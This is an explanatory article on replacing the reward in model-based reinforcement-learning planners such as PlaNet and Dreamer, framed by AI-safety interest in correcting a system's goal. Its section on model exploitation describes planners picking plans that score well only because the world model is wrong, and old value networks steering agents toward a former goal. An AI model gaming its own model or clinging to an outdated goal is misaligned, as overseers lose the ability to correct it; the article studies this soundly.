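# Swapping the reward in model-based planners with learned world models

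## What it takes to give a planner a new goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and use it to try out actions before taking them. PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero are the best-known examples. The layout of a building or the rules of a game do not depend on the agent's goal, so an agent with a good model might be able to take on a new goal if someone replaced only its reward. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner et al., 2019), which introduced PlaNet, lists this possible transfer as an advantage of learned dynamics, since they can be independent of any one task. Whether the swap works depends on how much the old goal has shaped the rest of the agent.

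AI safety researchers ask what it takes to give a planner a new goal because some proposals for controlling advanced systems rely on keeping a system's ability to predict separate from its goal, so that people could inspect, correct or replace the goal. If parts of the agent other than the reward also encode the old goal, replacing only the reward may leave behaviour that still serves it.

### A robot in a house

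Suppose, for example, that a robot is in a house with four rooms in a row: kitchen, hall, living room, bedroom. At each step it can move one room left or right. Its charger is in the kitchen, so it gets a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen and 0 for everything else. The episode ends when it reaches the kitchen.

This is a small Markov decision process, the standard formal description of such a problem. It has a set of states (the rooms), a set of actions, a transition model T that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a decision process without its reward function an environment, and one without its transition model a task. A reward swap keeps the environment and changes the reward in the task.

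A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The discounted return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, the robot's values are 1 in the hall, 0.9 in the living room and 0.81 in the bedroom. If the owner instead wants it to fetch laundry from the bedroom, the values become 1 in the living room, 0.9 in the hall and 0.81 in the kitchen. The doors still lead to the same rooms, but every value has changed, and the robot should now move in the opposite direction from the hall and the living room.

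The mathematics shows why people are hopeful about swaps all the same. The expected return of a policy π can be written as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a, and F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. F depends on the policy and the transition model but not on the reward. Anyone with a correct transition model can therefore score any policy for any reward: work out the visits, then multiply by the new numbers.

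A real robot gets camera images instead of room names. An encoder network compresses what the robot has seen so far into a latent state, a vector that stands in for the true state. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward predictor maps a latent state to an expected reward. The planner can then work entirely with these vectors, which is faster. Speed matters because, as Hafner and colleagues note, a planner may have to evaluate thousands of action sequences at every step.

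### Searching for actions or running a trained policy

An agent can use its world model in two ways, and they respond very differently to a new reward.

An agent can plan with a learned world model in two ways. In decision-time planning, it searches each time it has to act. It proposes several sequences of actions, rolls each forward in the model, adds up the predicted rewards, takes the first action of the best sequence, and starts again at the next step. PlaNet works like this, without any policy or value network. In background planning, the agent plans in advance. It generates imagined trajectories with the model and trains a network on them to output good actions directly. This network is an amortised policy, meaning that the computation for planning is done during training and acting then takes little computation. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, puts the Dreamer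 family in this second group.

If a robot that plans by search is given the laundry reward, its next plan can lead to the bedroom. A robot with an amortised policy will keep turning left in the hall, because its policy network hasn't changed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this as the main advantage of decision-time planning, because one can train the model on data without rewards and then use it to optimise any reward function. However, planning at decision time makes acting much slower.

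Knowing that an agent searches at decision time isn't enough to tell whether it can take a new goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) correctly names both MuZero and PlaNet as decision-time planners, but MuZero's search also relies on a policy prior (a network's guess at which actions are worth trying first) and on a value function for everything beyond the end of the search. The policy prior and value function both come from training on the old reward.

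### Where the old goal persists

Giving a planner a new goal involves checking the reward predictor, the value and policy networks, the features that the encoder and dynamics model keep, and the data that the agent collected while it pursued the old goal.

The reward predictor is the obvious part to replace, but replacing it is harder than it sounds. The robot's owner can say "bedroom", but the predictor takes a latent vector, and no one knows which numbers in that vector mean "bedroom". *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) starts from this lack of an interface. The paper also points to a part that is easy to forget, the predictor that Dreamer-style agents use to tell whether an episode continues. If it is left unchanged, the robot's model will still end every episode at the charger in the kitchen, which was the old goal.

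*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence on the value function. Its test has two rewarding places. The first gives a reward of 4 during initial training and 1 afterwards, while the second gives 2 throughout, so after the change the agent should head for the second from almost everywhere. However, after the change the agent gets experience only from a small zone around the first place, and leaving that zone ends the episode. The agent has to combine this new experience with what it already learned about the rest of the world.

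Wan and colleagues ran three simple agents, which store their models as tables rather than neural networks, on a grid version of this test. All three learned the first task about equally well, but only one then switched to the new task. That agent used its model to update the values of states picked at random from the whole grid. A nearly identical agent that updated only the value of its current state failed because the values outside the zone stayed as they were. Wan and colleagues believe this partly explains why MuZero did badly in an earlier version of the test.

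Their third agent failed for a different reason. A dynamics model can encode an old policy even if it contains no reward. This agent's model predicted two steps ahead from the current state and the first action. The second step also depends on the second action, so the predictions relied on the agent continuing to act as it did under the old reward.

Neural models may also fail to encode the features that a new goal depends on. If a robot has only ever needed its charger, its model may not encode whether the laundry basket is full. How much information is lost depends on the training signal. According to Tamassia and colleagues, MuZero's representations may depend entirely on the rewards seen in training, and Dreamer's only partly, because Dreamer also learns to reconstruct its observations. A value-equivalent model only has to give correct value updates for a chosen set of policies and value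 functions, so it can leave out the basket altogether.

Adapting to a new goal also depends on the training data. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, on a simulated two-jointed arm with camera input, and neither adapted. When DreamerV2 kept its store of past experience, the old rewards in it led the reward predictor to overrate the first target. When the experimenters cleared the store and refilled it with random episodes, the prediction for the first target became accurate, but the predictions for the rest of the space became very inaccurate because the network had forgotten what was no longer in its training data. The follow-up *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) avoided both problems by using separate models for separate parts of the space. Its agents corrected their reward estimate for the first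 target to about 1 and kept the second at about 2, while the ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer agents failed again.

This test is stricter than most reward swaps because nobody tells the agent that the task has changed. An owner who announces the change can also correct the outdated labels, but relabeling doesn't add new data. If the robot learned early on where the charger was and rarely went past the living room again, its data still covers the bedroom poorly.

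### A ladder of swaps

"Giving the agent a new reward" covers several procedures, and they differ a lot in cost.

| Swap | What it requires | What the agent learns anew |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a known reward function | A reward written in terms that the model predicts | Nothing, if the agent searches without old value or policy networks |
| Relabel stored data and fit a new reward predictor | The old experience, and a way to compute the new reward on it | The reward predictor |
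| Retrain the policy in imagination | A new reward from either of the rows above | The policy and value networks |
| Fine-tune in the real environment | Time, and fresh experience with the new reward | Potentially everything |

Tamassia and colleagues tried the first three in one project. They changed DreamerV3 so that it predicts reward from a few readable properties, such as the agent's coordinates. The agents learned to reach a goal in one room of a four-room world, or to push boxes to fixed targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. The researchers then wrote in a new goal, such as reaching the opposite room, and used tree search to plan for it without further training.

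With full supervision of the coordinates during training, this solved 102 of 135 test episodes, or 75.6%. The same search with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model solved 79.3%, so most of the failures came from the search. It had 256 expansions per step and no value function to guide it, and it often failed to reach distant goals. In the larger flat maze, it solved every easy and medium episode but only 22% of the hard ones. The old value function is useless after a swap, but discarding it also leaves the agent without guidance when its search finds no reward.

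Training a new policy in imagination helped agents adapt to a new goal. The agents with full supervision adapted to all five test tasks almost at once. Ordinary DreamerV3 got relabelled data, a new reward predictor and a new policy, but it succeeded only in the smallest maze, and only when its whole world model could also change. In two of the five worlds, it had not reliably learned even the original task, so only the other three provide much evidence about the swap.

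*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) reports a robot that transferred from one task to another while learning entirely in the real world, using demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. The paper's hypothesis, still unconfirmed, is that planning lets the learner disregard its old policy when that policy doesn't fit the new task.

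Results are not comparable between planners that are given the new goal in different ways. Success with an inserted reward and no further training is direct evidence that the dynamics model carried over. Success after fine-tuning is much weaker evidence, because almost any agent improves once it can gather new experience everywhere. Wan and colleagues left recovery speed under those conditions out of their measure of adaptivity for roughly this reason. Failure is just as ambiguous, because an agent that cannot infer the new reward from a few local samples might do well if given the reward function.

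### When the planner exploits the model

A planner can produce bad plans even when the new reward is correct and cleanly inserted. It searches for the action sequence that scores best in the model, and a sequence can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that driving at one stretch of the hall wall leads straight to the bedroom. A random walk would seldom run into this error, but a planner searching for the shortest route to the laundry will choose the route through the wall.

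This is usually called model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and earning high returns from them that don't carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines it formally. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that π scores higher than π′ under T but lower under T′. If T is reality and T′ is the learned model, the worse policy scores higher under the learned model. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable in finite decision processes. On any sufficiently rich set of policies, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy scores the same under it.

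The mistake can be worse when the agent looks further ahead. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01 in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. By the paper's exact bound, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a policy can look about 0.8 better than another under the model when it is actually about 0.8 worse, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the figure is about 50 out of 100. These are worst cases, and a typical model will do better.

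*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect in released world models. One of them, DINO-WM, plans towards a goal image. In each round, the planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, and samples the next round around those. The researchers executed the current plan after every round on a task that involved steering through a door in a wall. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted outcomes kept getting closer to the goal.

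Predicted cost was about as good as chance at separating failing plans from working ones. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the search ended with a failing plan on 14% to 68% of the problems it had solved at some earlier point. In the other six, it lost at most 8%. The wall task is a somewhat unusual case because the released training data contains position labels that disagree with the images, and the bad plans exploited this mismatch. Penalizing plans whose actions do not match the model's predicted movements raised success from 39% to 76% without retraining.

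A planner can be drawn to its model's errors without a new goal, but a new goal makes this more likely. While an agent like PlaNet trains, it collects data by following its own plans, so an error that attracts the planner soon shows up in the data and training can correct it. This correction happens along the routes the old reward favored. After a swap, the planner considers other routes, such as those into the bedroom in the robot example, which the model rarely or never saw in training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how unfamiliar action sequences push a model into such unfamiliar latent states, and how even small errors grow as the prediction continues.

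The standard defences keep the agent close to what the model has learned. *SAFER* lists several, including ensembles of models, short imagined rollouts that branch off from real data, and penalties on rewards that the model is unsure about. It also notes that these defences make the agent give up any improvement beyond the coverage of its data. If the new goal lies beyond that coverage, a cautious planner will keep the robot in the kitchen and the hall. The alternative in *Closing the Train-Test Gap* is to correct the trajectories that the planner proposes and fine-tune the model on them, but those corrections require access to the environment or a good simulator, so the swap is no longer easy.

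## PlaNet: planning with a separate reward predictor

Of the three agents, PlaNet has the fewest parts that could store an old goal, because it has no policy or value network. Hafner and colleagues built it to control simulated bodies from camera images alone, and tested it on six tasks from the standard DeepMind Control Suite: swinging up a pole on a cart, touching a target with a two-jointed arm (the "reacher"), running as a "cheetah", spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, and walking. After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet scored 951 out of 1,000 on walking. D4PG, a strong agent with no world model, scored 968 after 100,000 episodes.

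### The recurrent state-space model

A single camera image rarely shows everything that matters, so PlaNet carries a latent state from one step to the next. The state's deterministic part, h, has 200 numbers, which a recurrent network computes from the previous latent state and action. Its stochastic part, s, has 30 numbers, which the model draws from a normal distribution. In the robot's house, h could record that the laundry basket was full when the robot last passed it, while s could allow for the chance that someone has since closed the bedroom door.

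Hafner and colleagues call this design a recurrent state-space model. Dreamer uses it too, but trains a policy inside it.

| Part | Input | Output | Role in planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Previous h, s and action | New h | Rolls plans forward |
| Stochastic predictor | New h | Distribution over s, before the image arrives | Rolls plans forward |
| Encoder | New h and the new image | Corrected distribution over s | Finds the current state |
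| Image decoder | h and s | The image | None |
| Reward predictor | h and s | Expected reward | Scores plans |

The researchers also trained versions with only the deterministic part or only the stochastic part. Both parts mattered on all six tasks, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn at all. One reason they suggest is that a purely deterministic model can represent only one future, which makes its errors easy for a planner to exploit.

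At each time step t, the training loss is, on average over states drawn from the encoder,

L = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, sₜ) + KL[q(sₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | hₜ)],

where o is the image, r the reward, q the encoder and p the model's own predictions. The first two terms amount to squared errors in the predicted image and the predicted reward. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's estimate of s, made with the image, lies from the prediction made without it. Reducing this term is what trains the model to predict ahead. It does so only one step at a time, although the planner chains many steps together. Hafner and colleagues tried adding a loss on longer predictions, which helped some other models but slightly hurt this one.

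For a reward swap, the balance between the first two terms of this loss matters most. The reward helps shape the latent state, but each image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers and the reward has one, so the latent state has to hold a lot of information that isn't needed to predict the old reward. It may still lack the information a particular new goal requires. For example, a sock on the bedroom floor may cover only a few pixels, so a model can leave it out with almost no increase in the loss.

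### Choosing an action

PlaNet plans with the cross-entropy method, a search that repeatedly narrows a distribution over action sequences. With the paper's settings, one decision goes like this:

1. Start with a normal distribution for each of the next 12 actions, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 1,000 sequences of 12 actions.
3. Roll each sequence forward in latent space from the current state, and add up the predicted rewards.
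4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and refit the mean and spread of the distribution to them.
5. After 10 rounds of steps 2 to 4, output the mean of the first action.

The agent performs that action, observes the new image and restarts the search from mean 0 and variance 1. Each decision therefore requires evaluating 10,000 candidate sequences, or 120,000 predicted steps, without generating any images. On every task, planning with refitting beat a simpler planner that picked the best of 1,000 random sequences.

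*LeWorldModel* (2026) still uses this method, with 300 sequences and 30 rounds, but warns that the method may settle on a plan that is only locally optimal and works poorly with large action spaces.

### Replacing the reward predictor

The procedure uses the old reward only in step 3. If someone replaces the reward predictor there, the next decision is based on the new reward. None of the old plan carries over, because the search starts from scratch for each decision.

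The new reward must be computable from h and s. The most direct of several ways to arrange this is to relabel stored experience and fit a new predictor while the world model stays frozen. Hafner and colleagues did something close to this as a diagnostic. They froze PlaNet's dynamics model and trained small networks to predict the simulator's true positions, velocities and rewards from the latent state. The networks recovered most of this information, even from states that the model had predicted further ahead than the planner looks. A new reward for running backwards, for example, depends on such quantities. They did not plan with these networks, though, so the result shows that the information was available but not whether a planner could have used it without exploiting errors.

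*JEPA-TTT* (2026) plans with a readout of this kind. It fits a reward predictor to the features of a frozen image encoder, using pairs of observations and task scores, and then runs the cross-entropy method. Its experiments change the environment's dynamics and keep the reward fixed, so they don't test a reward swap.

Another option is to decode each predicted image and score it. This suits rewards that can be defined on images, but it is slower than planning in latent space. In one comparison in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020), a planning step took 10 seconds on one graphics processor when the reward came from PlaNet's latent state, and 101 seconds on eight graphics processors when it came from predicted images.

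The readable properties that Tamassia and colleagues added form a layer on top of the same recurrent state-space model. A network predicts a distribution over these properties, which then determines the predicted reward:

p(r | h, s) = Σ p(r | x) · p(x | h, s), summed over the possible values x of the properties.

If the goal is one square of a grid, the predicted reward is the probability that the agent is in the right column times the probability that it is in the right row. To change the goal, the user changes two numbers. When the agents received the true coordinates in only a few places during training, such as the centre of each room, their success rate fell only from 75.6% to 69.6%. But this layer doesn't help with goals that depend on a property outside the chosen list, even if the latent state contains the relevant information.

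Many recent planners have no reward predictor to replace. According to *LaLa-World* (2026), newer work often defines a world model as a model that predicts only future states, and plans towards an image of the goal.

### Goals beyond the horizon

PlaNet plans 12 decisions ahead, so it can't account for rewards beyond that point. To cover more simulator steps, it repeats each chosen action between two and eight times, depending on the task. Twelve decisions therefore cover 24 steps in walking, 48 in the reacher task and 96 in the cart-and-pole task, out of 1,000 in an episode.

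Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 in the bedroom and 0 elsewhere, and the bedroom is 30 decisions away. All 10,000 candidate sequences then score close to 0. The planner still ranks them, but the ranking reflects small errors in the reward predictor, so the refitting step concentrates the search on sequences that rank highly because of those errors. A better world model would not fix this. The owner could instead reward every metre of progress towards the bedroom, but would then have to work out what counts as progress, which is part of what the planner was meant to do.

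How badly this hurts depends on the search budget as well as the horizon. Hafner and colleagues ran their planner on the true simulator instead of a learned model, and it scored 964 on the reacher task, where the reward is sparse. Babaeizadeh and colleagues also planned with the true simulator, but their planner drew 128 candidates per round instead of 1,000 and scored 85. Yet the learned models they tested with the same planner scored between 480 and 801 on this task. One possible explanation is that a learned reward predictor blurs the reward around the target, so the predicted reward rises as the arm gets closer, whereas the simulator's reward is exactly 0 until the arm touches the target. If so, an exact sparse reward written by hand could be harder for PlaNet to plan for than an approximate one fitted to data.

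A longer horizon is the obvious remedy, but it requires more computation and can make planning worse. In their adaptation test with two targets, Wan and colleagues found that some PlaNet runs got stuck on the worse target even before the reward changed. They fixed this by raising the horizon to 50 steps, the rounds to 25 and the candidates to 4,000, which requires about 42 times as many predicted steps per decision. When Hafner and colleagues varied the settings on the cheetah task, again with the true simulator, 6 steps were too few, about 8 were best, and much longer horizons did worse because there were more sequences to search.

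The planner's settings can reflect the old task even though they contain no reward. The horizon is easy to change, but the number of repeats per action is not, because the dynamics model has learned to predict the result of, for example, eight repeats at once. Hafner and colleagues chose only this setting separately for each task. If a new goal needs finer control, the model has to be retrained at a shorter time step.

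The PlaNet paper also suggests learning a value function to account for rewards beyond the planning horizon. The TD-MPC agents take this approach. According to *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), they plan over a short sequence in latent space, add a value network's estimate at the end, and use a policy network to guide the search. This is sensible for one fixed goal, but it makes swapping the reward harder because both networks have to be retrained for the new one.

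Some methods let a planner look further ahead without storing a goal. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a second model that predicts over longer periods. A high-level planner searches with that model and passes intermediate latent states to the ordinary planner as subgoals. On a real robot, this method solved, without any task-specific reward, tasks that require moving away from the goal first.

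Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning that Transfers using Random Features*, avoid rolling a model forward at all, since errors build up at every step. They choose a large number of random functions φₖ of states and actions. For each one, a network ψₖ learns the total that φₖ will accumulate if the agent carries out a given sequence of actions. When a new reward r arrives, linear regression finds weights w such that

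r ≈ Σ wₖφₖ, and therefore return ≈ Σ wₖψₖ.

This works because returns are linear in the reward, as in the earlier formula for J(π). The planner can then score action sequences for the new goal straight away, and the paper reports transfer between rewards in simulated manipulation and locomotion. But if the action sequence is shorter than the period over which ψₖ adds up, the rest of the total still depends on how the agent acted afterwards in the training data.

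### One agent, six tasks

Hafner and colleagues say that learned dynamics can be independent of any task, but none of their experiments puts a new reward into a known environment. In the closest experiment, they trained a single PlaNet agent on all six tasks together. The agent collected one episode of each task in turn, without being told which task it was facing. It learned to solve all six, somewhat more slowly than six separate agents did.

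This shows that one model can represent the dynamics of several quite different bodies. But each body had only one reward, so the reward predictor could recognise the cheetah in the image and predict a reward for speed. Such an agent could not tell two goals apart in the same environment, because the images would be the same. A real test of swapping the reward would keep the cheetah and reward it for something new, such as running backwards.

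### Predicting images or only rewards

If the image loss keeps PlaNet's latent state general, it matters whether image prediction is worthwhile even for the original goal. Babaeizadeh and colleagues compared five kinds of model on seven control tasks, all with the cross-entropy method and without a policy or value network. One kind predicted only rewards, while the other four, including PlaNet, also predicted images.

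When each agent collected its own data, PlaNet scored 426 on the cheetah task and 645 on walking, while the reward-only model scored 102 and 156. The gap shrank when all five models trained on the same pooled data, with PlaNet scoring 502 against 217 on the cheetah task and 552 against 300 on walking. It disappeared on the reacher and ball-in-cup tasks, where all the models scored above 900.

The reward-only model had about 82,000 parameters to PlaNet's 5.5 million, but its small size probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers had also tried PlaNet without image prediction, and chose the smaller network because it did better overall. They also had PlaNet predict only part of each image while still giving it the whole image as input, and performance rose with the share of pixels it had to predict.

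This was the situation in 2020 for agents that only plan. The later TD-MPC agents learn their latent states from rewards and values. The comparison scored every model on the reward it had trained with, so it suggests that predicting images helps an agent learn its first task. It did not test whether this also helps with a second task, although it would be surprising if a model trained to reproduce the whole scene were worse prepared than one trained only to predict the reward.

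### Data collected for the old goal

Pooling the data also changed which models looked good. On the ball-in-cup task, the reward-only model scored 205 with its own data and 985 with the pooled data. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, because 205 is an average and 985 is the 90th percentile of 100 episodes. Even so, a lack of good data probably explains much of the model's poor first result.

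PlaNet begins with 5 episodes of random actions, then adds another episode after every 100 training updates, choosing actions with its planner and adding some noise. Hafner and colleagues compared this with an agent that collected only random episodes. Collecting episodes with the planner helped on all six tasks, and was necessary on the cart-and-pole, finger and walking tasks. This makes sense for the walker, since random actions rarely get it to its feet, and a model can't learn how walking works from episodes in which the walker stays on the floor.

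The same result is a problem for a reward swap, because planned data favours the old goal and random data may never reach the interesting parts of the environment. A PlaNet agent that has learned to walk has plenty of experience of being upright, which would help if the new goal were to run, but it may have very little experience of rolling over. Plan2Explore, which a later section covers, tries to avoid this problem by having the agent seek out situations where the model is uncertain.

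A newly fitted reward predictor can also be inaccurate where it has little data. In another experiment on the cheetah task, Babaeizadeh and colleagues trained their models only on states with low rewards and tested them on states with high ones. The two designs that had done best on the task, including PlaNet's, underestimated the high rewards. Relabelled data from an old goal may well have a similar gap, with few examples of success at the new goal. If the predictor then underestimated the rewards of the states the owner wants, the planner would be less likely to head for them.

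A later experiment shows that PlaNet can handle a changed reward when outdated rewards are removed from its training data. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) returned to the two-target test that PlaNet and DreamerV2 had failed. They kept the planner the same and changed how the agent manages its memory. When a new experience arrives from a part of the environment that the memory already covers well, the agent deletes the reward of the oldest experience nearby. It keeps the images and actions, so the dynamics model can still learn from them, but the reward predictor no longer trains on the outdated reward.

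With this modification, both agents averaged close to the best possible score over ten runs after the reward changed. PlaNet's search worked once the reward predictions were right.

The conditions were favourable. Random actions were enough to explore the whole space, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues put the average distance to a target at about 25 actions. The second target had also given a reward from the start, so the agent had learned to recognise it and predict its reward long before it became the better choice. The robot's bedroom would be a harder case because it never gave a reward under the old goal.

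## Dreamer: a new reward requires a new policy

Dreamer uses the same kind of world model as PlaNet but doesn't search when it acts. In *Dream to Control* (2019), Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues added two networks to the model. The actor is an amortised policy that maps a latent state to an action. The critic is a value function that maps a latent state to the total reward expected from there if the actor chooses the actions. Both learn from trajectories that the world model generates, a method called imagination training.

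This made the agent faster to train and better at its tasks. Dreamer took about 3 hours to train for a million environment steps, while PlaNet took about 11. Across 20 control tasks with camera images, Dreamer averaged 823 points out of 1,000 after five million steps, and PlaNet averaged 332. Much of the gain comes from the critic, which estimates the rewards beyond the end of an imagined trajectory. With imagined trajectories of 20 steps, Dreamer beat both PlaNet and a version of itself without a critic on 16 of the tasks and tied on the other four.

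This change makes it harder to swap the reward, though. Dreamer uses its reward predictor only during training, so replacing the predictor has no effect until someone retrains the actor.

### How the actor and critic learn

The third version, DreamerV3, learned more than 150 tasks with a single set of hyperparameters, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, reported. Its imagination training repeats these steps:

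1. Take some stored experience and compute the latent states for it.
2. From each of these states, roll the model forward for 15 steps, with the actor choosing the actions.
3. Predict the reward, the chance that the episode continues, and the value along the way.
4. Combine these predictions into a target return for each imagined state, and train the critic to predict it.
5. Make the actor more likely to repeat actions that did better than the critic had predicted, and less likely to repeat those that did worse.

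The target return at step t is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁],

where r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The number λ, set to 0.95, controls how far the target relies on the rest of the imagined trajectory instead of the critic's estimate. At the last imagined state there is no trajectory left, so the target is simply v.

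DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 300 steps away still counts for about 40% of its value, but an imagined trajectory covers only 15 steps. When the goal is far away, the actor therefore learns almost entirely from the critic's estimates.

An old critic can therefore steer the actor away from a new reward. Suppose the robot's owner adds a reward of 0.5 for reaching the bedroom and removes the reward for the charger, but keeps the old critic. The actor imagines one step from the living room, with γ = 0.9. Moving right into the bedroom earns 0.5 and ends the episode. Moving left earns nothing but leads to the hall, which the old critic still values at 1 because the charger is next door. The target for moving left is 0.9, which is higher than 0.5, so the actor learns to move away from the bedroom. More training would eventually lower the critic's estimate for the hall, but until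 then the actor learns from values learned for the old goal.

### What has to change

| Part of the agent | What trained it | After a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, dynamics and image decoder | Stored images and actions, plus some influence from reward and value errors | Can stay, if the latent state holds what the new reward depends on |
| Reward predictor | Stored rewards | Replace it, or fit it to relabelled data |
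| Continue predictor | Records of where episodes ended | Replace it if the new goal ends episodes elsewhere |
| Critic | Imagined returns and, in DreamerV3, stored rewards | Retrain |
| Actor | Imagined returns and the critic | Retrain |

The stored rewards in the critic's row are easy to miss. The original Dreamer trained its critic only on imagined trajectories. DreamerV3 also trains it on real trajectories from memory, using their recorded rewards, with a weight of 0.3. Even if the owner gives the world model a perfect new reward function, the critic will still train partly on the old goal unless the owner also relabels the rewards in memory or turns off this part of the loss.

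The robot's episodes always ended at the charger, so its memory contains no example of the robot leaving the kitchen. The owner can relabel the continue predictor's data to say that the episode goes on, but the dynamics model has never been trained on what comes next. This hardly matters in a four-room house with the laundry at the other end, but it would matter if the old goal were on the way to the new one.

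Since Dreamer's world model is essentially PlaNet's, an owner could also avoid retraining a policy by discarding the actor and the critic and searching in the model instead. This makes acting slow again and brings back PlaNet's trouble with distant rewards. The experiments with named properties, described below, include both retraining and search.

### How much the old reward shapes the world model

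All of this assumes the first row of the table can stay unchanged. If the latent state contained only what the old reward required, a new actor and critic would have little of the information they need for the new reward.

Hafner and colleagues tested which training errors shape DreamerV3's latent state. Normally, the encoder learns from errors in reconstructing observations and in predicting rewards and values. The researchers trained two altered versions on 14 varied tasks. In one, the reward and value errors no longer changed the latent representation, so the reward predictor and the critic had to use features learned for reconstruction. In the other, the reconstruction errors no longer changed it, so only the reward and value errors did.

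Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction. The researchers contrast this with earlier algorithms, including MuZero, that often learn from task signals alone, and they suggest that later versions could pretrain on data without rewards. The supplement to the preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) adds that learning from reward and value errors still improves performance on some of the tasks.

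The version without reward and value errors is more relevant to a swap because its reward predictor had to predict the reward from a latent state that no reward had shaped, as a new reward predictor must. This worked, which is good evidence that Dreamer's latent state is fairly goal-neutral. PlaNet offers weaker evidence because its experiments never separated the two signals this way.

It isn't proof, however, because the researchers blocked the reward from the representation but not from the data. The agent still went where its reward led it, so its model was trained on the parts of the environment that the task required. Each agent also had only one reward, which was used for both training and scoring. The tasks where reward errors did help are a further reason for caution. The reward may have helped there by making the model keep small details that hardly affect the reconstruction. Training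 on the old reward would help keep the details that the old goal needs, but not those that only a new goal needs.

The original Dreamer paper had already given evidence for this. Hafner and colleagues compared three ways of learning the latent state. Reconstructing images worked best on most tasks. A contrastive objective, which trains the latent state to identify its own image among others, solved about half of the tasks. Predicting only rewards was not enough. They thought it should be enough in principle, given a large and diverse dataset. But even then, the model would be sufficient for the reward it had learned to predict, and not necessarily for another.

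### Dreamer 4: video first, rewards later

If the world model doesn't need the reward, it can learn before anyone has chosen one. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built Dreamer 4 more or less along these lines. It replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and has 2 billion parameters. They trained it mainly on Minecraft, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in three phases:

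1. The world model learns to predict video, with the players' actions as an additional input where they are available.
2. The researchers add inputs that name a task, and outputs that predict the actions and rewards for that task. The policy starts by imitating the human players.
3. The policy improves through imagination training, together with a new value output. The transformer itself stays frozen.

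The task enters the transformer as extra tokens, which receive information from the rest of the network but can't send any back. Swapping the task therefore changes the predicted video only through the actions. Without this restriction, a model given the task "get a diamond" could learn to predict diamonds, since players with that task tend to find them.

The data can cause a similar problem. Half of the training sequences in the second phase show a player accomplishing one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues used these for imitation but left them out of the video prediction loss to avoid optimistic predictions, since a model that sees mostly successes will predict success too often. An agent that has become good at its old goal fills its memory with the same kind of data, so the old goal can also bias its dynamics model in this way.

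The agent learned without playing the game. In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A version that started from the same world model but only imitated the players did worse. That version did better than one starting from Gemma 3, a general model trained on images and text, which suggests that predicting video had produced features useful for acting.

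Some of the best evidence that the model is useful for many goals comes from a test without a reward or a policy. A person supplied the goals and did the planning, playing inside the world model to attempt 16 tasks such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat. The model predicted the results well enough for 14 of them, compared with 5 for the best earlier Minecraft model. However, its memory goes back only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason, which would be a serious problem for a goal that depends on what the player is carrying.

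Dreamer 4 also needs few recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its predictions reached 85% to 100% of the accuracy achieved with the full set, depending on the measure. In another experiment, the model received actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, but saw video of the game's two other dimensions, which look very different. In those dimensions, it still reached 76% to 80%. When it was trained on the Overworld alone, it gave poor predictions from starting points in the Nether, one of the other dimensions. The training data therefore still has to cover the environments the model will predict, but much of it can be video without recorded actions.

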